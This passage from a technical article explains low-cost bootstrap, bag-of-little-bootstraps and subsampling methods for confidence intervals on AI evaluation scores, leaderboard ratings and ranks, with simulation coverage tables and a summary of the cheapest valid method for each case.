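The method works because, in large samples, the error in the full-data estimate and the difference between each resampled estimate and the full-data estimate have approximately the same normal distribution. The error and these differences are also approximately independent of one another. Dividing the error by S cancels the unknown standard deviation, which leaves a t distribution. The ordinary bootstrap needs many resamples because it treats its estimate of the standard deviation as exact.

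Lam tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets of 100 points each, estimating the 60th percentile of a skewed distribution. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals in that test. The extra width comes from his formula for large samples and is relative to an interval based on unlimited resamples.

| Resamples | Multiplier t | Average extra width | Coverage, cheap bootstrap | Coverage, percentile bootstrap |
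|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.71 | 417% | 92% | Not possible |
| 2 | 4.30 | 95% | 93% | 32% |
| 5 | 2.57 | 25% | 92% | 69% |
| 10 | 2.23 | 11% | 92% | 80% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 2% | 94% | 92% |

Ten resamples are therefore a reasonable minimum. For Jordan's regression, they would take about five and a half hours, compared with 23 days for 1,000. But with only ten, the interval's width varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 23% of its mean, so two analysts with the same data could report noticeably different intervals.

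Lam's proof requires only that the resampled estimates vary around the original estimate in about the same way that the original varies around the true value. A cluster bootstrap meets this condition when there are many independent clusters, so the method should work if each resample draws authors at random and includes all of each drawn author's items. It can't correct an item-level bootstrap that misses the author effect, because the larger multiplier only allows for noise in S.

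### Combining it with BLB

Lam also describes a version of BLB that needs less computation. It takes a single subset of b items, computes the estimate on it, and draws r resamples of nominal size n from it. S now measures the distance between the resampled estimates and the subset's own estimate, but the interval is still centred on the full-data estimate. The interval is valid for any number of resamples as n and b grow, under nearly the same conditions as ordinary BLB.

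The next table compares the computing time for a slow estimator on a million independent items, assuming that the time for a fit is proportional to the number of distinct items. Times are in units of one fit to the full dataset and exclude the initial full-data fit.

| Method | Work, in full fits | Average extra width |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, 1,000 resamples | 632 | None |
| BLB, ten subsets of 15,849, 100 resamples each | 16 | None |
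| Cheap bootstrap, 10 resamples | 6.3 | 11% |
| BLB, ten subsets of 3,981, 100 resamples each | 4 | None |
| Cheap BLB, one subset of 15,849, 50 resamples | 0.8 | 2% |
| Cheap BLB, one subset of 3,981, 10 resamples | 0.04 | 11% |

Ordinary BLB takes far less computation than 1,000 bootstrap resamples, the comparison its developers made. But at the subset size they recommend, it takes more computation than ten resamples of the full dataset. Small subsets save the most computation in the lower-compute version of BLB. With 50 resamples, this version adds less computation than one full fit and gives an interval that is only 2% wider on average.

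The interval then depends on a single subset. For an accuracy score of 70%, a subset of 3,981 items adds a negligible error of less than 1% to the standard error, while a subset of 77 authors adds about 8%. In the evaluation with 100 dangerous answers among the million, a subset of 3,981 items usually contains no dangerous answers, and the interval would then have zero width. The cheap bootstrap on the full data is much safer in that case, but the formula is better still because a failure rate is an average.

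### Cheap subsampling

Drawing with replacement causes problems when the estimator uses cross-validation, which fits a model on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. Ohlendorff, Munch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference* that copies of the same data point can end up in both parts, so the test data are no longer independent of the data used to fit the model. In their example, this made a badly overfitted model look better than the correct one. In simulations with cross-validation, the cheap bootstrap had poor coverage, which got worse with more resamples.

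BLB could have the same problem, since a resample repeats each item many times. It avoids the problem if each item stays a single weighted entry that the cross-validation never splits.

Ohlendorff and colleagues instead draw r subsamples of b items without replacement. Their interval is

full-data estimate ± t × √(b/(n − b)) × S,

with t and S defined as in the cheap bootstrap. The square root does the rescaling that subsampling needs. For an average, a subsample's score varies around the full-data score with variance σ²(1/b − 1/n), and multiplying this by b/(n − b) gives exactly σ²/n. The more familiar factor √(b/n) ignores the overlap between the subsamples and the full dataset, which is why large subsamples gave intervals that were too narrow in the simulations described earlier.

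The method has been proved valid for independent data with any fixed number of subsamples, provided that the subsample size b grows and stays below a fixed fraction of the sample size n. In 2,000 simulated datasets of 8,000 points, five subsamples gave coverage between 94.5% and 95.8%, with intervals about 25% wider than the formula's. With 25 subsamples, they were about 4% wider. These simulations used subsamples of 50–90% of the data, so they are weak evidence of how well very small ones work. For clustered items, the natural extension is to subsample authors, keeping all of each author's items together, and to count authors instead of items in the square root.

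### Where BLB could still pay

BLB is worth considering if the estimator is slow, accepts weights, has no convenient formula, and behaves on a small subset as it does on the full data. Few evaluation scores meet all four conditions.

Leaderboard ratings are the most obvious candidate for the bag of little bootstraps, but refitting the basic model behind them takes no longer as votes accumulate. The ratings usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, a form of logistic regression in which the probability that one AI model beats another depends on the difference between their ratings. According to the blogger Clayton, Chatbot Arena's creators fitted it with a standard logistic regression routine. However, the basic model needs only the number of wins for each pair of AI models. With 200 AI models there are 19,900 pairs, so even 10 million votes can be summarized in a small table of win counts.

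That shortcut no longer works when the statistical model includes features of each vote, such as the length and formatting of the two answers. LMArena fits models of this general kind. Each vote may then need its own entry, and a bootstrap over millions of them could be slow. The sandwich formula still applies, so BLB would mainly serve as a check on it. That check makes sense if someone doubts the large-sample approximation for AI models with few votes, but BLB's small subsets also work worst for those models.

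BLB may be better suited to item-response models. These assign a difficulty to every item and an ability to every model, and estimate them all together from the right and wrong answers. With a million items this can be slow, and a formula for the intervals is harder to derive because the number of difficulties grows with the number of items. BLB would draw single items, or all of an author's items together, and keep all the models' answers to each item together. Every fit would have to set the scale the same way, for example by setting the average ability to zero. BLB would give intervals for the models' abilities, but not for the difficulty of a particular item, because most subsets would not contain that item.

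BLB could help with scores that are computed over the whole dataset and don't reduce to totals, such as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one. Computing it for each resample requires the items in score order, with their weights, but a program can sort each subset once and reuse the order. Sorting a million items takes about a second, so BLB would save a useful amount of time only if the dataset were much larger or the score more complicated.

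### Sparse comparisons and ranks

Ratings can be impossible to estimate from a small subset. A model that won all its comparisons has no finite Bradley–Terry rating, because a higher rating always fits the data better. A model that lost them all has no finite rating either, because a lower one always fits better. More generally, if the models split into two groups and no model in one group beat a model in the other, the data don't determine a finite distance between the groups.

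Suppose a new model appears in 500 of a million votes and wins half of them. A subset of 3,981 votes contains about two of its comparisons on average, and in about 60% of subsets the model has no wins or no losses. With 15,849 votes per subset, this still happens in about 4% of subsets. Drawing a million times from the subset doesn't help, because a comparison missing from the subset is missing from every resample. A penalty on extreme ratings would keep the estimates finite, but the interval would partly reflect the penalty.

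A subset would need 100,000 votes to include about 50 of the new model's votes. Ten subsets with 100 resamples each would then take as much work as 100 full fits, compared with six for the cheap bootstrap. Retired models may add to the problem. They collect no new votes, so their comparisons make up a shrinking share of the data and of every subset. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) finds that Arena retired many models without notice and that this contributed to unreliable rankings.

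Ranks need a different method even when the ratings are sound. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) simulated leaderboards with and without ties between equally good models. Bootstrap intervals for the ranks had 98% coverage without ties but 66% with them. Intervals based on pairwise tests between models, corrected for the number of tests, had 98% coverage with ties. LMArena also avoids bootstrapping ranks. It computes a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose entire rating interval lies above its own, and finds the worst possible rank in a similar way.

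### The cheapest valid method

The table applies to intervals for a wider population of items, when the full-data estimate has already been computed. "Many clusters" means at least several dozen, with none large enough to dominate the result.

| Reported number | Dependence | Cheapest valid method |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Independent items | Ordinary formula, or the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores near 0% or 100% |
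| Average | Many clusters, possibly nested | Clustered formula at the highest level that a new draw would replace |
| Average | Few clusters of similar size | Clustered formula with a small-sample correction and a t multiplier |
| Average | Many authors crossed with a few runs | Clustered formula by author plus a run term, with a t multiplier (approximate) |
| Perplexity, F1 or BLEU | Independent items or many clusters | A formula, or a bootstrap of stored totals |
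| Bradley–Terry ratings | Independent votes or many voters | Sandwich formula, with slopes added up by voter if votes are clustered |
| Slow estimator without a formula, stable on small subsets | Independent items or many clusters | Cheap BLB over items or whole clusters |
| Slow estimator that depends on rare items or sparse comparisons | Independent items or many clusters | Cheap bootstrap on the full data, if the rare cases are numerous enough there |
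| Slow estimator with cross-validation | Independent items | Cheap subsampling |
| Ranks | Same items for every model | Pairwise tests with a correction for multiple comparisons, clustered if the items are |
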